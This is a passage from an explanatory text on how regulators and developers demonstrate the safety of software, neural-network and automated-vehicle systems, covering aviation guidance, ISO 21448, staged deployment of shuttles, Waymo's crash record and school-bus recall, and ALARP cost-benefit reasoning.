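|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | deploy |
| no | yes | stay in |
| yes | no | stay in |

The first two tests differ only in the left wheel and the first and third only in the right wheel, so together they show that each condition affects the outcome. A decision with ten separate conditions can need as few as 11 tests, compared with 1,024 for every combination. But these tests check only whether the program follows the rule, so a program that followed an unsafe rule exactly would pass all three. In 1993, an Airbus A320 overran the runway in Warsaw, partly because a requirement of this kind delayed its spoilers and thrust reversers.

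According to Littlewood and Strigini, authorities following DO-178B, the earlier version of the guidance, require a very low failure probability that nobody can prove a system achieves, so they certify the system by "some other, insufficient method". Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that some people called this summary a caricature. Their more specific criticism is that nobody has systematically collected evidence about how well the recommended practices work, such as how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

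Daniels and Tudor answer with the safety record described earlier, which contains no case of a passenger jet being lost because software developed under the guidance failed to meet its requirements. If the 27,012 commercial jets they count in service flew a billion hours in total over the nearly 30 years of that record, then by the rule of three the average rate of such losses is below 3 in a billion hours at 95 per cent confidence, which is close to the official limit.

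This is good evidence that the process usually works, but it is an average over many programs and so is weak evidence about any new one. It also leaves out flawed requirements, which Daniels and Tudor call the weak link. They list four accidents to which software contributed by doing what its requirements specified, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. If these four are counted, the same billion hours would support only a limit of about 9 in a billion. Both 737 MAX crashes happened within two years of the model's entry into service, despite the good average across programs. Tudor's company sells a tool for the formal methods that he and Daniels recommend as a remedy.

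Regulators don't always rely on the development process alone. According to Daniels and Tudor, the European aviation regulator EASA told a meeting that a careful development process could not be the only protection against a shared fault that disables all the flight controls. Developers can meet this demand, for example, by having separate teams write different software for the same task. Daniels and Tudor object that EASA took its position from a draft it had never formally issued, and that the research behind the position doesn't support it. EASA's demand resembles ONR's demand for a separate backup, although ONR prefers a backup without a computer.

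Structural coverage reveals little about a neural network, so EASA's guidance of March 2024 adds what it calls *learning assurance*. This covers how developers choose the training data, define the operational design domain (ODD) and show that the model works on data it was not trained on. The guidance applies to systems that assist people or work with them, but not to systems that replace them. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation.

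### What the rules for automated vehicles require

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe a trend in new technologies from detailed standards towards approaches that set objectives and leave developers to show how they meet them. The standards for automated vehicles follow this trend. The older standard ISO 26262 deals with malfunctioning electronics, but an automated car can also cause a crash when every part works as designed, for example because its camera and software can't recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume. Salako and Muhammad explain that ISO 21448 covers such dangers.

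ISO 21448 classifies situations as known or unknown, and as dangerous or harmless. Developers must reduce the risk from known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is reasonable. They set an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of collisions, and work out how much testing would support a claim to meet it. UL 4600, an American standard, lists what a safety case for an automated vehicle should cover and requires an independent assessment of the case.

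| Rule or standard | Does it give a number? | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | No, the developer chooses one | That the search for dangerous situations was good enough and the remaining risk is reasonable |
| UL 4600 | No | An independently assessed safety case |
| UN rules of June 2026 | The drafts rely less on pass/fail tests | A safety case, safety management and monitoring in service |
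| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | An indicative 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation | Analysis, tests and audited safety management |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | No | Safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, under principles the government has to set |

The EU's figure allows one death in ten million hours. A fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate this rate at 95 per cent confidence, which would take a hundred cars 34 years of driving day and night. Manufacturers can use the figure to guide design and analysis, but they cannot confirm it on the road before launch. The regulation also allows them to use other measures if they can show that these exclude unreasonable risk.

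The British standard, which compares a vehicle with a careful and competent driver, is easier to explain to the public but harder to test against. Such drivers rarely have serious accidents, so comparing accident rates takes many miles of driving. A court or an inspector can still use the standard to judge a single decision, such as whether a careful driver would have pulled out in front of a motorcycle. The manufacturer can use such judgements to decide whether the vehicle passes each test, but the results show how often it would fail on the road only if situations occur in the tests about as often as they do in real use.

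### Releasing a few vehicles first

If tests before release can't demonstrate the required safety, operating the system can supply some of the missing evidence. Littlewood and Strigini suggest setting less demanding requirements for some systems early in their working life. The decision to deploy is then openly about which risks are acceptable, and nobody has to claim more than the technical evidence supports.

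Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini developed *confidence bootstrapping*, a method for automated vehicles. As Salako and Muhammad describe it, the developer starts with little exposure and increases it as safe operation accumulates. Conservative Bayesian inference gives a lower limit on the chance that a given amount of further operation will also be free of failures.

As a simplified example, suppose the town is 90 per cent sure that its shuttle has no fault that could cause a collision when merging, and each shuttle merges 200 times a day. The town reviews the fleet every 50 days and adds shuttles only if there has been no collision. From the third stage on, it doubles the fleet each time.

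| Stage | Shuttles | Merges in this stage | Earlier merges without a collision | Chance of no collision in this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 0 | at least 90% |
| 2 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | at least 97.4% |
| 3 | 2 | 20,000 | 20,000 | at least 97.4% |
| 4 | 4 | 40,000 | 40,000 | at least 97.4% |
| 5 | 8 | 80,000 | 80,000 | at least 97.4% |
| 6 | 16 | 160,000 | 160,000 | at least 97.4% |
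| 7 | 32 | 320,000 | 320,000 | at least 97.4% |

The figure stays at 97.4 per cent because each stage has as many merges as all the earlier ones together. A more cautious town could make each stage a tenth as long as the record so far, which would raise the figure to 99.6 per cent. If the shuttle has also passed 300,000 random merges in tests before release, and those merges represent the route, the figure for the first stage is at least 99.8 per cent.

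Releasing the shuttles in stages limits the damage a fault can do before anyone reacts, but it doesn't make the shuttle safer. The chance of no collision over all seven stages is at least 90 per cent, and it would be the same if the town released all 32 shuttles on the first day. Suppose a fault causes a collision once in 2,000 merges, and the town needs a day to withdraw the fleet. The town should expect 0.1 further collisions during that day if one shuttle is running, and 3.2 if all 32 are. A fault this common has a 99 per cent chance of causing a collision in the first stage, while the fleet is still small.

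Rare faults are more likely to go undetected in the early stages. A fault that causes a collision once in 200,000 merges has only a 5 per cent chance of causing one in the first stage, and a 20 per cent chance of causing none until all 32 shuttles are running. The calculation also assumes that the software and the route stay the same, so it would be safer to add vehicles on the same route first, and to start again with a single shuttle on any new kind of road.

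Many people object to staged deployment on ethical grounds because the public bears the risk of the test. Passengers can decide not to board the shuttle, but a cyclist at the junction hasn't agreed to take part, and the operator gets the evidence and most of the profit. Staged deployment is supposed to find out whether the shuttle is safer than human drivers, so the common reply that it would kill fewer people than human drivers do, and shouldn't be delayed, assumes the result. A better reply is that societies already let learner drivers practise on public roads, with restrictions and an instructor. By the same reasoning, staged deployment seems defensible if the existing evidence suggests that the shuttle adds no risk for people nearby, the first stages limit the possible harm (for instance with low speeds and an attendant on board), and someone other than the operator can stop it.

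### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, published its approach to safety cases in 2023. The company aims to show that there is no unreasonable risk. It considers hazards from the vehicle's components, from its driving behaviour and from everyday operation, and uses several kinds of evidence for each. It expects to update the safety case as the software and service change.

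In 2025 Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* comparing the company's driverless cars with human drivers. It covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death were 85 per cent less frequent than for human drivers in the same areas (95 per cent confidence interval: 39 to 99 per cent). Injury-causing crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96 per cent less frequent.

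The interval for serious crashes is wide because there were few such crashes, but even its lower end is a substantial improvement. The evidence about deaths alone is much weaker, since 56.7 million miles is only about a fifth of the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated a demonstration would need even if no one died. The comparison also covers only the places where Waymo operated and the software versions it used there.

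In October 2025 the American road safety regulator began investigating whether Waymo's cars were driving past stopped school buses. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended, because children may be crossing the road. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted about 20 cases in which a Waymo car illegally passed one of its buses, and it reported further cases after Waymo changed the software. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software of about 3,000 cars. Nobody had reported an injury in these cases.

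The crash statistics could hardly have revealed this fault. Their oracle is whether the car crashed, so a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone counts as driving safely. Cars also encounter stopped school buses on few of their miles, mainly at certain times of day. A scenario test with a stopped bus could have found the fault much sooner if its oracle checked whether the car obeyed the law and the test included the arrangements of bus, stop sign and traffic in which the car failed.

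The absence of injuries proves little about the danger. Even if the 20 passes were independent tests, the lack of injuries would rule out only an injury rate above about 14 per cent per pass, at 95 per cent confidence. The regulator didn't need to know the actual rate, because the law is meant to stop drivers from taking this risk with children at all. The large sample was strong evidence that Waymo's cars caused less injury overall, but this one configuration still needed a repair.

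### Severity, reversibility and cost

The more severe a failure could be, the more evidence regulators require. For nuclear plants, ONR's expectations are strictest where a failure could release large amounts of radioactive material. Showing with 99 per cent confidence that a minor system fails at most 1 time in 10 takes 44 tests without a failure, about a thousandth of the number needed for the most important class of system. For a minor system, a review of the design may also replace a detailed analysis of the code.

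It also matters whether anyone can undo the decision. The town can withdraw its shuttles overnight, although it can't undo an injury one of them has caused. A reactor is harder to return to its original state once the plant is radioactive. ONR therefore expects long tests on site before that point, for example 12 months for a reactor's complete safety system. Staged deployment is most useful when early failures are likely to be minor and the operator can stop quickly. It works poorly for a system whose first failure could be catastrophic, because the evidence would arrive too late.

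In Britain, a system that meets its numerical target may still not be safe enough, because the law also requires operators to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). They may reject a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, includes an appendix on cost-benefit analysis.

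Suppose the town's fifty shuttles have 36 collisions a year, as calculated earlier, and one collision in 500 kills someone, which gives 0.072 deaths a year. A radar monitor for the whole fleet would prevent half of these deaths and cost £100,000 a year. If the town values preventing a death at £2 million, the monitor is worth about £72,000 a year, leaving injuries aside. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, but under the British rule the town should probably install it, because a cost of 1.4 times the benefit isn't grossly disproportionate. If the monitor cost £2 million a year, 28 times the benefit, the town could reasonably refuse.

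The same principle limits how much testing and analysis a developer has to do. For example, EDF and AREVA's *PCSR* (2012), the safety report for the UK EPR, covers one of the reactor's class 2 systems, which had a claimed pfd of 1 in 100. The companies estimated that analysing all the software of the system's platform would take many tens of person-years, and judged this not reasonably practicable for such a modest claim. They proposed to review a sample of the key software and run 500 statistical tests based on realistic emergencies.

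Passing all 500 tests would support the claim at 99 per cent confidence, which takes 459 tests without a failure. The tests could also reject a good system, since one with a pfd of 1 in 1,000, ten times better than the claim, has a 39 per cent chance of failing at least once. The companies would then have to find the cause and repeat the tests. They must have preferred that risk to the cost of the full analysis.

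EDF and AREVA treat small bought-in devices similarly. If the supplier of a class 2 device won't disclose its code, statistical testing can replace a code review. The companies must first show that they tried to get the code and that no suitable alternative device comes with access to it. For a class 1 device, they require the code. If the town followed these rules for its sealed door interlock, it would first have to look for a supplier willing to disclose the code. If it found none, it could rely on statistical tests for a modest claim, but it could not use the interlock as the main protection against a fatal accident.
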